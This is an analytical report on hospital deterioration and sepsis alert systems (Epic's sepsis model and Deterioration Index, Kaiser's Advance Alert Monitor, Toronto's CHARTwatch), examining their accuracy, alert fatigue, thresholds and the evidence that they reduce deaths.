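Epic disputed the Michigan findings in a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. It argued that the researchers had tested a hypothetical set-up without the tuning that hospitals do before going live. Epic said a threshold of 6 would suit a rapid response team that wants to catch more cases, but ward doctors and nurses should have a higher one. It added that in live use the model would probably have identified the 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed.

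A different threshold would not have solved the model's problems, although hospitals do need different thresholds for different staff. The hospital's own operations committee had chosen the threshold of 6, which Kamran and colleagues note was within Epic's recommended range of 5 to 8. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms but missed more than the 67% of cases the model already missed. Changing the threshold could not have improved the AUROC, which covers all thresholds. The 183 patients are Epic's best argument, because some of them might have received antibiotics sooner. Whether that justifies the other alerts depends on what other work staff would have neglected while responding to them.

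### The second version

Epic said it had begun work on a new model in February 2021, months before the Michigan study appeared (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, Becker's Hospital Review, 2022). The new version uses gradient-boosted trees, and each health system trains it on its own patients before switching it on. It is trained to predict sepsis as defined by Sepsis-3, a standard clinical definition that requires a suspected infection and worsening organ function. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, but more than 100 still had the original.

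*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test so far, covering 227,091 encounters at four American health systems, including Michigan. The new version's AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version on the same patients. With thresholds set to catch 60% of cases, the new version's positive predictive value was 13% to 26%, compared with 7% to 14% for the old one. The new version also kept most of its accuracy when the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians had ordered antibiotics, cultures or lactate.

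This is an improvement, but staff would still get many false alarms, with 21 to 35 alerts to deal with for each case of sepsis caught within the next 12 hours. The model also needs a blood count to make a reliable prediction in the first hour. At Michigan, 30% of the patients with sepsis met the definition within that hour and without a blood count, so the researchers left them out. A hospital that included them would find a lower sensitivity.

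The high AUROCs are partly due to the mix of patients. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran the new version silently on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts. Its overall AUROC was 0.89, but 68% of the encounters were emergency visits after which the patient went home, and a patient with a sprained ankle is easy to rank below one with pneumonia. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUROC was 0.75. Dutta and colleagues also judged individual scores by whether sepsis followed within eight hours. By that measure, the AUROC was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care.

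The positive predictive value also depended on the definition of sepsis. It was 11.4% with Sepsis-3, 6.8% with the definition used for American hospital quality reporting, and 5.9% with the one used for public health surveillance. As with the Danish xAI-EWS, a patient whose infection nobody suspected cannot count as a case, so any alert about them is scored as false.

### How alert fatigue arises

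*Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* quotes a definition of alert fatigue in which a physician becomes less responsive to a type of alert after repeated exposure to it. By this definition, a large number of ignored alerts is not enough to show fatigue. The loss of response can spread to other types of alert, so a poor sepsis alert might make staff slower to react to a useful warning about a drug.

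*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* aims to distinguish between two proposed mechanisms of alert fatigue. In cognitive overload, a clinician receives more information than they have time to assess, so even accurate alerts go unread. In desensitisation, a clinician who keeps seeing the same uninformative alert learns to dismiss it without reading it. A hospital can reduce overload by sending less information or having someone with more time assess it, but it has to remove repeated and false alerts to reduce desensitisation.

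The evidence that more alerts cause staff to pay less attention is weaker than the frequent use of the term "alert fatigue" suggests. A 2026 review, *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, cites a British study in which nurses who got more than 20 alerts per shift reported less vigilance and more overrides than those who got fewer than 10. The study relied partly on the nurses' own reports and surveyed them only once. Nurses with many alerts probably also had sicker patients and less time, which could produce the same result.

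### Measuring the burden and the response

The simplest measure is the number of alerts per patient-day. Tweedy, Mehta and colleagues (2026) reported it in *P-WIN deployment* for a deterioration model that ran silently for 90 days in a children's intensive care unit in Philadelphia. The model produced 0.21 alerts per patient-day, or about one per patient every five days, and detected 73% of critical events. An older rule-based tool produced fewer alerts, 0.12 per patient-day, but detected only 39% of events. Alerts per patient-day should therefore appear alongside sensitivity, because a tool can produce fewer alerts by missing more events.

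In Philadelphia, the model correctly predicted a first critical event in 12% of admissions with an alert, but only 4% of individual alerts were correct. The 4% figure is closer to what nurses would experience, because they have to respond to each alert.

These figures describe exposure to alerts and can't measure fatigue, because staff don't see the alerts from a silent system. To study how staff respond, hospitals record the share of alerts they acknowledge, the time they take to respond, and the share they override, either by dismissing the alert or by declining to do what it recommends. Each measure has a weakness. A nurse may click "acknowledge" because she has read the alert or because she wants it off the screen. Response time depends on staffing and means little unless it is measured up to the moment someone reaches the patient.

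Override rates are the most common measure of alert fatigue and the easiest to misread, because many overrides are justified. Clinicians override 49% to 96% of alerts about prescriptions and similar orders, and people often cite these figures as proof of fatigue. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity*, a 2026 review, lists duplicate messages, known exceptions and sound clinical decisions among the reasons for overrides, and recommends recording why staff override an alert.

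### Fatigue or good judgement

A nurse who overrides 88 of 100 sepsis alerts has an override rate of 88%, whether or not she overrides the right ones. Suppose 12 of the alerts are right. If she acts on those 12, she has made no mistakes, but if she is too tired to read the alerts and acts on 12 at random, she will probably find only one or two of the patients with sepsis.

To tell whether staff are overriding alerts out of judgement or fatigue, a hospital needs to know which alerts were right. Staff who judge each alert will override false ones much more often than true ones, while staff who have stopped reading them will override both at similar rates. The hospital also needs to track how staff respond to equally accurate alerts over time, because a rising override rate alone doesn't show fatigue. At two American medical centres, the override rate for drug allergy alerts rose from 83.3%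 in 2004 to 87.6% in 2013, which could mean that doctors had grown tired of the alerts or that the alerts had become less relevant.

In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, a 2026 interview study of hospital staff, one participant dismissed alerts that appeared when they opened a chart, because the alerts interrupted a specific task. Some participants felt less fatigue from useless alerts because they had stopped relying on them. Not relying on alerts may be sensible when the system is bad, but it could become dangerous if the hospital later installs a better one and staff treat it the same way.

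### A more accurate alert that prescribers still disliked

Better accuracy does not guarantee that clinicians will find an alert useful. *Clinician Perception of a Machine Learning-Based Early Warning System* (Ginestra, Giannini and Schweickert, 2019) reports a frequently cited survey about a different sepsis alert, Early Warning System 2.0. 30% of nurses but only 9% of prescribers (doctors and advanced practitioners) said the alert had changed how they managed the patient. Six hours after the alert, 42% of nurses and 16% of prescribers considered it helpful.

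The conference abstract *Clinician Perception of the Effectiveness of an Automated Early Warning System* reports a positive likelihood ratio of 13, meaning that an alert multiplied the odds of severe sepsis by 13. The Michigan counts imply that an alert from Epic's original model multiplied the odds by about 2. The definitions and patients differed, but the gap is large enough to suggest that inaccuracy was not the only reason for the poor ratings.

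Prescribers may already have known about many of the patients. A doctor who had started antibiotics before the alert would truthfully answer that it changed nothing. Nurses may have found more to do, such as checking vital signs more often or calling the doctor. The survey ran for six weeks, starting five months after the alert went live, so it can't show whether opinions had worsened with exposure. It measured whether clinicians found the alert useful, which is related to alert fatigue but not the same thing.

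### A higher threshold

Raising the threshold is the easiest way to reduce false alarms, but it also makes the model miss more cases. Dutta and colleagues provide enough data to calculate how many more the new version of Epic's model would miss. The table shows the results per 10,000 encounters, of which 294 involved sepsis.

| | Threshold of 9 | Higher threshold, set for 60% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
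| Sensitivity | 82.4% | 60% |
| Positive predictive value | 11.4% | About 20% |
| Encounters flagged | 2,124 | 881 |
| Sepsis cases caught | 242 | 176 |
| Sepsis cases missed | 52 | 118 |
| False alerts | 1,882 | 705 |

The higher threshold removes 1,177 false alerts but misses 66 more cases, so the hospital avoids about 18 false alerts for each additional case it misses. A rapid response nurse with time to check charts might prefer the lower threshold, while a ward doctor with 20 patients might prefer the higher one. The choice also depends on what happens to missed cases, because a miss is much less serious if staff usually notice the sepsis anyway.

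Raising the threshold further brings diminishing returns. The positive predictive value never exceeded 50%, even at scores that few patients reached. Hospitals also can't safely copy each other's thresholds. In the study by Wong and colleagues, reaching 60% sensitivity required a threshold of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia.

### Two-stage alerts

In a two-stage system, a sensitive model flags many patients and a second check, which can be software, selects those who warrant an interruption. *Artificial Intelligence-powered tiered early warning framework addressing high false alarm rates* (Wu, Mai and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, developed to predict death in hospital using data from 174,292 emergency visits in China and the United States. Dividing patients into tiers with stricter thresholds raised the positive predictive value from 9.8–18.8% to 32.5–40.5%.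 A language model then reviewed each patient's risk factors and filtered out implausible alerts, which raised the positive predictive value by a further 11.5% in external validation.

Much of this gain comes from a stricter threshold, which, as usual, also misses more cases. Wu and colleagues report that over 98% of the patients labelled low-risk survived, but a system that labelled everyone low-risk would be right more than 95% of the time, because fewer than 5% of such patients usually die. The team tested the system only on past records.

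The second check can also be a person. Duke University Hospital in North Carolina sent its Sepsis Watch alerts to rapid response nurses. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* explains that the hospital chose them because experience with an earlier system had suggested that frontline staff were too fatigued by alerts to be the right recipients. Other hospitals have nurses screen alerts remotely. Screening protects ward staff from interruptions, but the hospital has to pay for it, and each case waits until a nurse can review it.

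### Silence after an alert

A model that recalculates every 15 minutes could alert staff 96 times a day about a patient who stays above the threshold. An eight-hour silent period after each alert would reduce this to three. Repeat alerts are common even in systems that alert less often. *Barriers and facilitators to effective electronic health record-based sepsis screening* found that 51% to 54% of sepsis alerts in a children's intensive care unit at Michigan were repeats.

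The Duke Institute for Health Innovation reports that Duke's automated NEWS alert failed to reduce deaths or unexpected intensive care transfers and caused considerable alarm fatigue among nurses. Duke then built a simple logistic regression model, followed by a machine-learning model that went live in May 2025 on intermediate and step-down units. The machine-learning model recalculates each patient's risk every 20 minutes. If the risk is high, it pages one charge nurse on the response team, then sends no more alerts about that patient for six hours. The nurses helped Duke lengthen this pause from the original four hours and exclude patients receiving comfort care only.

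By April 2026, the system had sent 3,966 pages about 1,437 hospital stays. Duke reports a rate of 8.7 pages a day, but the total since launch averages about 12 a day. The longer silence and the new exclusion may explain the difference.

Silencing further alerts for a time after each page reduces the number of alerts without making any single alert more accurate, as Wong and colleagues found when they simulated an eight-hour period. It also risks blocking an alert that is needed. If a nurse answers a page at ten in the morning and finds the patient comfortable, a six-hour silence blocks another page until four in the afternoon, even if he deteriorates at half past eleven. A hospital could allow a new alert during the silence when a patient's risk rises sharply, but this would produce some extra alerts.

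### Display without interruption

Hospitals can also show the risk on a patient list or a watchlist and let staff look when they have time. This suits a model whose alerts are more useful over a whole stay than over the next few hours. With the new version of Epic's model, staff would need to consider 4 to 8 flags to find one patient who develops sepsis at any point in the stay, compared with 21 to 35 to find one who develops it within 12 hours.

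The drawback is that nobody may look in time. Even a pop-up can come too late if it appears only when someone opens the patient's chart. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* notes that an emergency physician may have 15 to 20 patients at once and never open the relevant chart. The hospital therefore sent the alerts from its sepsis model, COMPOSER, to nurses, who open charts more often.

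### Which remedies have helped patients

Researchers have tested how whole alert systems affect patients' outcomes, but the studies above do not compare different thresholds or silent periods. The closest evidence for a remedy concerns screening by nurses. Nurses passed on about 55% of COMPOSER's alerts to physicians, and deaths from sepsis fell after the hospital introduced the system. Patients whose alerts reached a physician were more likely to get timely antibiotics. However, nurses probably passed on the clearest cases, which physicians would have treated quickly anyway, and the hospital did not compare screening by nurses with sending the same alerts straight to physicians.

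A randomised trial at MetroHealth, a health system in Cleveland, produced some evidence in favour of Epic's original model. The trial sent alerts to clinicians and pharmacists in the emergency department. In Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*, Epic's representative said that patients with sepsis received antibiotics almost an hour sooner and had shorter stays. The model was more accurate there than at Michigan, with an AUROC of 0.77 in a later study of the same emergency department. The pharmacists may also have helped, since they could speed up the antibiotics themselves. The trial shows that a mediocre model can be useful when staff respond promptly, but an emergency department is very different from a ward.

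The before-and-after evidence is harder to believe. Dutta and colleagues describe a study by Cull and colleagues in which the odds of death from sepsis were 44% lower after a hospital introduced an alert based on the original model. That study identified sepsis from billing codes, and greater awareness of sepsis may have led staff to diagnose milder cases, which would lower the death rate even if no more patients survived.

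A 2026 preprint, *Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow*, compared 14,254 encounters after clinicians could see Epic's model with 86,884 encounters before. In the later period 1.21% of patients died, whereas a statistical model trained on the earlier period predicted 1.82%. Hospital deaths from all causes were therefore a third lower than predicted. Since about one in three patients who die in American hospitals has sepsis, the alert would have had to prevent nearly every death involving sepsis to account for this difference. A change in the mix of patients more likely explains much of it, particularly as the later period covered only four months and sepsis was less common then.

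## Alerts with a required response: Kaiser Permanente and Toronto

Kaiser Permanente Northern California, a health system with 21 hospitals, took screening by nurses further than the hospitals described so far by hiding the risk scores from ward staff. Specially trained nurses working away from the wards receive the alerts, and each alert starts a fixed series of steps. St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto sends its alerts straight to ward doctors and nurses, along with a protocol for what to do next. Both reported fewer deaths, but each introduced the software and the response together, so the results don't show the effect of the software alone.

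### Kaiser's hourly score

The Advance Alert Monitor estimates the chance that a ward patient will die there or need an unplanned transfer to intensive care within the next 12 hours. In *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration*, Escobar and colleagues (2020) describe the model as a discrete-time logistic regression. It divides each stay into short periods and estimates the risk in each from the record at that point. They developed it on 649,418 hospital stays between 2010 and 2013, of which 19,153 included a deterioration. The inputs are vital signs, laboratory tests, neurological status, a severity-of-illness score, an index of long-term conditions, time in hospital, and the patient's recorded wishes about resuscitation.

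Every hour, the software recalculates each patient's risk of deteriorating within the next 12 hours, and it raises an alert if the risk reaches 8%. The model has an AUROC of 0.82. At the 8% threshold, its sensitivity is 49% and it produces one new alert a day for every 35 patients. A patient who only just reaches the threshold still has about a 92% chance of not deteriorating in that time. An alert this early does not need an immediate response, so someone has time to read the chart before interrupting staff on the ward.

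### From the remote nurse to the bedside

Suppose a woman with pneumonia reaches the alert threshold. The alert goes to a remote nurse and doesn't appear on her own nurse's screen. The remote nurse reviews her chart and contacts the rapid response nurse at her hospital, who carries out a structured assessment and calls her doctor. Hospitals in the programme have rapid response nurses on duty at all hours, and these nurses have no regular patients of their own.

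The doctor can start a "clinical rescue" protocol, which may include moving the woman to intensive care before she collapses. The doctor can also request an urgent palliative care consultation, instead of the rescue protocol or alongside it. That option matters because the software also scores patients who have declined some or all forms of resuscitation. It excludes only those in intensive care or receiving comfort care alone. At a pilot hospital in Sacramento, the rapid response nurse could start the medical response, a structured conversation about the patient's wishes, or both. Afterwards the remote nurse keeps following the patient and checks that staff have completed the required steps.

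Escobar and colleagues do not describe any automatic explanation of the score. The remote nurse can work out a likely reason from the chart, including the notes and the treatment plan, and pass it on to a colleague. In the pilot, which began at two hospitals in 2013, clinicians could see the scores on a dashboard updated every six hours. When Kaiser extended the programme, it moved to hourly scores and remote nurses, and hid the scores from hospital staff to limit alert fatigue.

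### Nineteen hospitals, one after another

Kaiser introduced the programme at its other 19 hospitals between August 2016 and January 2019. The staggered start allowed comparisons within the same month between hospitals that had the programme and those that didn't yet. At the beginning of 2018, for example, seven hospitals were using it and twelve were not. The three hospitals where Kaiser expected the most deaths and other outcomes went first, in random order. The order of the other sixteen depended on geography and on when the implementation teams were free.

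The researchers calculated every patient's hourly scores from stored records, so they could identify patients who would have triggered an alert if the programme had been running. They compared 15,487 stays in which an alert led to a response with 28,462 comparison stays, including stays from the year before the first hospital started the programme. The main outcome was death within 30 days of the first alert. The team had planned to use 90 days but shortened the period because Kaiser wanted results sooner.

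The last column of the table covers patients who never reached the threshold. The researchers included them to check whether attention to patients with alerts had harmed the others.

| Outcome | Without programme | With programme | Adjusted ratio, patients with alerts (95% interval) | Adjusted ratio, patients without alerts (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death within 30 days | 20.4% | 15.8% | 0.84 (0.78–0.90) | 0.97 (0.93–1.02) |
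| Intensive care admission | 20.9% | 17.7% | 0.91 (0.84–0.98) | 0.94 (0.89–0.99) |
| Alive, at home and not readmitted at 30 days | 62.5% | 66.3% | 1.04 (1.02–1.06) | 1.00 (0.99–1.00) |
| Rate of discharge (above 1 means shorter stays) | 7.2 days | 6.5 days | 1.07 (1.03–1.11) | 0.98 (0.97–0.99) |

The percentages and average stays are unadjusted figures for patients who reached the threshold, and the stays include only those who survived. Deaths in hospital fell from 14.4% to 9.8%. Deaths within 30 days also fell by 4.6 points, so the programme did not simply move deaths from the hospital to patients' homes, as more palliative care might have done.

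After adjustment, Escobar and colleagues estimate that the programme prevented 3.0 deaths per 1,000 eligible patients (interval 1.2 to 4.8), and 520 deaths a year in total. The total looks slightly too high, because 3.0 per 1,000 across 153,000 eligible stays a year is about 460. It seems to include patients admitted directly to intensive care, whom the alerts did not cover.

### What else changed at Kaiser

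The unadjusted reduction in the risk of death was 23%. The reduction was 16% after adjustment for permanent differences between hospitals, trends over time, and patients' age, diagnosis and severity of illness.

At the first six Kaiser hospitals to start the alert programme, mortality among patients who reached the alert threshold fell from about 21% to 16%. At the last six, which had the programme for less than four months, it fell from about 20% to 11%. There is no obvious reason for alerts to work better when they are new, so something else was probably lowering recorded mortality late in the study. Deaths may have been falling across Kaiser anyway. The researchers also counted patients with incomplete follow-up as survivors, which would make the programme look better if most of those patients came from the final weeks, when every hospital was using it.

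Intensive care admissions fell by 9% among patients with alerts and by 6% among those without, so much of the 9% may reflect a general change in who went to intensive care. Deaths are more convincing evidence that the alerts helped, because they fell by 16% among patients with alerts and by only 3% among the others, a change too small to distinguish from none. A general improvement in care could still explain this difference if it helped the sickest patients most.

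Escobar and colleagues found no clinically significant differences in vital-sign checks, treatments or changes to patients' care directives, and could not identify exactly what clinicians did after an alert or when. Patients were less likely to die without a palliative care referral, but a referral doesn't explain why fewer of them died. The researchers say they cannot rule out a broad change in the hospitals' culture as an explanation. If some hospitals also gained rapid response nurses with no other patients as part of the programme, those nurses may have helped regardless of the score.

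Kaiser Permanente (2020) credits the fall in deaths to close collaboration among staff and the design of the workflow as well as the software. A hospital that bought only the score would have little reason to expect the same result. It might also struggle to copy the workflow, since Kaiser spreads the cost of its remote nurses over 21 hospitals. Kollef and colleagues (2014) ran a much smaller randomised trial in which a rapid response team received automated alerts. They found shorter stays but no change in deaths or intensive care admissions.

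Even with these doubts, the Kaiser study is stronger evidence than a simple before-and-after comparison because it covers many hospitals, includes comparisons from the same months, and counts deaths from all causes. The alerts and the response together probably saved lives, though perhaps fewer than the main estimate suggests.

### CHARTwatch and its four routes to staff

St. Michael's introduced CHARTwatch in 2020 on its general internal medicine ward, which has 78 beds and about 4,000 admissions a year. According to *From compute to care* (Pou-Prom, Murray and colleagues, 2022), the model uses age, sex, and six-hour averages of vital signs and laboratory results. For each measurement, it also uses whether staff took it in that period and the number of hours since the last one. *CHARTWatch AI tool reduces risk of unanticipated death in hospitalized patients*, an announcement from Unity Health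 Toronto, the network that runs the hospital, reports more than 100 inputs in total.

The calculation has two stages. The first produces a score using multivariate adaptive regression splines, which fit a bent line to each input so that risk can rise slowly over one range and steeply over another. The second is a logistic regression that uses this score, its change since the previous period and its change since the start of the stay. Patients then fall into a low-, medium- or high-risk group.

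The team ran the software for several months before any clinician saw the results, and found that it was treating "NA", the laboratory code for sodium, as "not available". The team also dropped medications and nursing notes as inputs because the database connections were unreliable, and this did not reduce accuracy.

The hourly results reach staff in four ways:

- A message goes to the doctors' team phone and the charge nurse's phone when a patient becomes high-risk.
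- The doctors' electronic handover list shows every patient's risk group.
- The charge nurse gets an email twice a day and uses it to assign experienced nurses to high-risk patients, and to avoid giving one nurse several of them.
- The palliative care team gets a daily email listing new high-risk patients, and asks their doctors whether a consultation would help.

After an alert, the software sends no more alerts about that patient for 48 hours. After that, it sends another only if the patient has left the high-risk group and returned to it. It also sends none for 24 hours after a patient comes back from intensive care, because the critical care team is already following them. In March 2022 the hospital added a limit of five alerts per patient.

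These rules kept the average to 2.6 alerts a day for about 84 patients, or one for every 32 patients. That is close to Kaiser's rate, although Toronto sends its alerts directly to the ward. Clinicians had asked for no more than two false alerts for each true one. In use, 27% of the patients with alerts died, went to intensive care or the ward's higher-care beds, or moved to palliative care, so there were nearly three false alerts for each true one. For death and intensive care alone, the positive predictive value was 26% and the sensitivity was 57%.

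### The response in Toronto

The care pathway sets out actions and time targets for doctors and nurses but leaves room for clinical judgement. Pou-Prom and colleagues say it calls for measuring vital signs every four hours. Yuna Lee, who heads the hospital's general internal medicine division, told Unity Health Toronto that senior staff assess the patient right away and nurses check on the patient every one to two hours.

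Staff did not always carry out the required response. In the first months, an average of 65% of patients with alerts had at least four sets of vital signs taken in the next 24 hours, rising to 74% by early 2022. This measure is lenient, since a check every four hours would produce about six sets, and it does not show how soon a doctor arrived.

The phone message gives the patient's name and record number, a warning that the patient "is high risk for transfer to ICU or death", and a link to a short description of the pathway. It gives no reasons for the prediction. The developers thought that detailed explanations could overload clinicians or suggest false causes, and tried to earn trust by showing staff how they had tested the model. They also compared the model's predictions with more than 3,000 that doctors and nurses had made about their own patients. A doctor who gets the message knows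 what to do next, but has to find out from the chart and the patient what is wrong.

### Deaths before and after CHARTwatch

*Clinical evaluation of a machine learning–based early warning system for patient deterioration* (Verma, Stukel and colleagues, 2024) evaluated CHARTwatch by comparing 9,626 admissions between November 2016 and June 2020 with 4,023 between November 2020 and June 2022. The study also followed 8,470 admissions to the cardiology, respiratory and kidney units, which did not use the system. The main outcome was what the hospital calls unanticipated death, meaning death in hospital among patients not receiving palliative care.

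| Wards | Before | After | Adjusted relative risk (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General internal medicine, with CHARTwatch | 2.1% | 1.6% | 0.74 (0.55–1.00) |
| Cardiology, respiratory and kidney units, without it | 2.1% | 1.9% | 0.89 (0.63–1.28) |

The 26% reduction in the hospital's headline comes from the first row. In absolute terms, it is half a percentage point, or about 20 deaths among the 4,023 admissions. The SGEM (2024), a podcast that appraises medical research, calculated that the result would lose statistical significance if seven patients had had a different outcome.

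Only the fall in deaths on the CHARTwatch wards was statistically significant, but deaths also fell by an estimated 11% on the comparison wards, so the right test is whether deaths fell more on the CHARTwatch wards. A scoping review, *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, lists the study as using this method, known as difference-in-differences. Dividing the relative risk on the CHARTwatch wards (0.74) by that on the comparison wards (0.89) gives 0.83. If the two groups of wards are independent, the published intervals imply a 95% interval for that ratio from about 0.52 to 1.32. The data are therefore compatible with CHARTwatch roughly halving these deaths, having no effect, or increasing them by almost a third.

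CHARTwatch's main outcome, unanticipated deaths, can fall without the system saving anyone. CHARTwatch emails the names of high-risk patients to the palliative care team. If a dying patient moves to palliative care as a result, the death no longer counts as unanticipated. Earlier palliative care may still be much better for that patient. Kaiser's 30-day mortality avoids this problem because it includes every death in that period. Total deaths would be a more reliable test of whether CHARTwatch saves lives.

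### The pandemic and other changes in Toronto

The whole period with CHARTwatch fell during the COVID-19 pandemic, and most of the earlier period came before it. The researchers excluded patients with COVID-19 or influenza, but the pandemic also affected everyone else on the ward. Pou-Prom and colleagues report that general internal medicine was mainly responsible for ward patients with COVID-19. The hospital rearranged the ward, moved patients to other units and created new clinical teams. The comparison units can correct for changes that affected the whole hospital, but not for changes that affected general internal medicine more.

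The patients may have changed too. According to Unity Health Toronto, 1,656 patients became high-risk in the earlier period and 482 in the later one. These are about 17% and 12% of admissions. The alerts can't easily explain this drop, because staff receive them only after a patient has become high-risk. Either the later patients were less ill when admitted, or something about the recorded data made the software score them lower.

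The researchers used overlap weighting, a form of propensity score weighting that gives the most weight to patients who could plausibly have been admitted in either period. As in the Danish study, the weights can't account for unrecorded differences, such as a reluctance to come to hospital during the pandemic.

The SGEM also raises the concern that staff may have been more careful because they knew the hospital was evaluating them. Another concern is that four of the researchers had invented CHARTwatch and could receive a minority stake in Signal1, the company that later acquired it. The podcast's guest, Michael Page, leads the commercialisation of AI at Unity Health, so the appraisal is not fully independent either, though it is fairly critical. It recommends a randomised trial across several hospitals before emergency departments adopt the system. The developers had considered a trial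 but estimated that they would need more than 30,000 patients to detect a 10% reduction in deaths.

### The 2025 follow-up

In 2025, Colacci, Pou-Prom and colleagues used the same two periods to examine whether CHARTwatch worked equally well for different groups of patients. According to *Equity Signals from a Deployed Early Warning Model*, a summary of their paper, sensitivity was similar across age, sex, homelessness and type of neighbourhood. Specificity was lower among the oldest patients, so they had more false alerts.

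The follow-up also reports some of the care patients received between the alert and the outcome. After the launch, staff recorded high-risk patients' vital signs more often and gave more antibiotics, and several groups received more glucocorticoids, drugs that reduce inflammation. Use of intravenous fluids did not change consistently. The pathway calls for more frequent vital signs, so this increase is better evidence of a changed response than Kaiser could provide. The changes in drugs are harder to interpret because prescribing may have shifted during the pandemic for other reasons.

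The largest change was among patients experiencing homelessness. The share with a new order recording their wishes about resuscitation rose from 2.7% to 27.5%, with no significant change among other patients. The pathway may have prompted conversations that staff had previously missed with this group. But the pathway was for all high-risk patients, so it is odd that it had this effect on only one group, and another hospital initiative could have contributed.

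No group had a statistically significant change in unanticipated deaths, total deaths or transfers to intensive care. Each group was much smaller than the full study, so these analyses could easily have missed a moderate benefit, and they do not show whether CHARTwatch reduced total deaths. Colacci and colleagues also had no data on how clinicians used the alerts.

CHARTwatch also faces the retraining problem described earlier. Pou-Prom and colleagues are looking for substitute labels that would still mark patients as high-risk when staff have prevented their deterioration.

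### More escalation at Mount Sinai

*Machine Learning Alerts to Prevent Escalation of Care* describes a study of 2,740 adults on four medical and surgical units at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. For one group, the software sent alerts based on the predicted likelihood of deterioration to the patients' nurses and doctors or to a rapid response team of intensive care physicians. For the comparison group, it generated alerts but did not deliver them. The model was probably MEWS++, which the hospital developed from its own past records and named in a trial registration, Veeva's *Realtime Streaming Clinical Use Engine for Medical Escalation*.

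HospiMedica's *AI-Generated Real-Time Alerts for Declining Health Speeds Up Treatment* reports that patients whose teams received alerts were 43% more likely to have their care escalated and significantly less likely to die. In their abstract, Mount Sinai's *Real-Time Machine Learning Alerts to Prevent Escalation of Care* (2024), the researchers had instead hypothesised that alerts would reduce escalations, presumably because early treatment on the ward would make some of them unnecessary.

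More escalation could mean that staff reached patients sooner, or that they stepped up care for patients who would have recovered anyway. The lower death rate favours the first explanation. However, the alerts were not assigned at random, and with only four units, a difference in staffing or in how ill the patients were could have affected both results. Any other change on a unit with alerts, such as a more experienced charge nurse, would be hard to separate from the effect of the software.

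## One score, different responses: the Epic Deterioration Index at Stanford and in New Jersey

Kaiser Permanente and St. Michael's developed their own scores, which few hospitals have the staff to do. Hundreds of American hospitals use the Epic Deterioration Index instead, because it is built into the record system they already have. Stanford Hospital in California and RWJBarnabas Health, a group of hospitals in New Jersey, used it to prompt different responses. Stanford alerted the patient's own nurse and doctor, and found fewer escalations but no measurable change in deaths. RWJBarnabas paged the rapid response team, and found more calls to the team and fewer deaths.

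### How the index works

Every 15 minutes, the index converts 31 items from the patient's record, including vital signs, laboratory results, nursing assessments and age, into a score from 0 to 100. Epic trained it to predict an escalation within 12 hours or death within 38 hours (Byrd, Southwell and colleagues, 2023, *Validation of a Proprietary Deterioration Index Model and Performance in Hospitalized Adults*). An escalation is a transfer to intensive care or a call to the rapid response or resuscitation team.

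The model is an ordinal logistic regression, which handles outcomes that can be ranked, in this case no event, escalation and death. In its usual form, it adds up the weighted inputs once and uses the same sum, z, for every outcome:

chance of outcome k or worse = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(cₖ − z)),

where cₖ is a fixed cut-off, higher for death than for escalation. With invented cut-offs of 4 for escalation and 6 for death, a patient whose inputs add up to 3 has a 27% chance of escalation or death and a 5% chance of death. In a model of this form, a finding that raises the predicted chance of escalation or death must also raise the predicted chance of death alone.

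Byrd and colleagues ran the index at eight Minnesota hospitals without showing clinicians the scores. Only 8.2% of scores above about 64 were followed within 12 hours by the patient dying, going to intensive care or needing a ventilator, so a score of 65 does not mean a 65% risk. Scores that high preceded only 10.8% of the deteriorations. The index was 56% as sensitive in patients under 60 as in older patients.

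Stanford Medicine (2023) reports that the index explains each score by showing users how much each input contributed. These contributions can come directly from the weighted sum. A North Carolina nurse told UNC Health (2022) that she used the index to follow the trend in a patient's health and see why it might be getting worse.

### What Epic has published

More than 100 American hospitals had adopted the index before anyone independently evaluated it, according to *Evaluating a Widely Implemented Proprietary Deterioration Index Model among Hospitalized Patients* (2021). A University of Michigan paper from the same year, *Predicting Intensive Care Transfers and Other Unforeseen Events*, notes that Epic had not publicly shared the model's structure, parameters or training procedures.

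By 2023, enough was public for Byrd and colleagues to describe the type of model, the outcomes it predicts and its inputs. Detailed demographic information about the patients in the training data was still not public, and Epic did not report accuracy by race, ethnicity, age or sex. For the last point, they cite *Assessment of Adherence to Reporting Guidelines by Commonly Used Clinical Prediction Models*, in which Lu, Callahan and colleagues (2022) checked the documentation of 12 models from one vendor against 220 items requested by reporting guidelines. The median model's documentation covered 39% of the items.

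Epic has also changed how it measures accuracy. It first reported an AUROC of 0.801, based on each patient's highest score and whether deterioration followed at any time. In late 2022, it began judging every score separately, because this "more accurately represents the experience clinicians have when using the model", and the AUROC became 0.710. In Minnesota, however, the AUROC was higher by individual score (0.759) than by highest score (0.685).

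*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled seven outside studies with 542,983 patients and found 0.79 for the index, well above the 0.65 for Epic's original sepsis model. However, Edelson and colleagues ranked the index below NEWS at Yale.

### Stanford's joint review

Before using the index, Stanford tested it on 6,232 of its own hospital stays in early 2020 (Holdsworth, Kling and colleagues, 2021, *Predicting and Responding to Clinical Deterioration in Hospitalized Patients*). Clinicians wanted enough time to act, so the team counted only rapid response calls and intensive care transfers that came 6 to 18 hours after a score. The AUROC was 0.70. At a threshold of 65, one in five alerts was right and the index caught one in five events.

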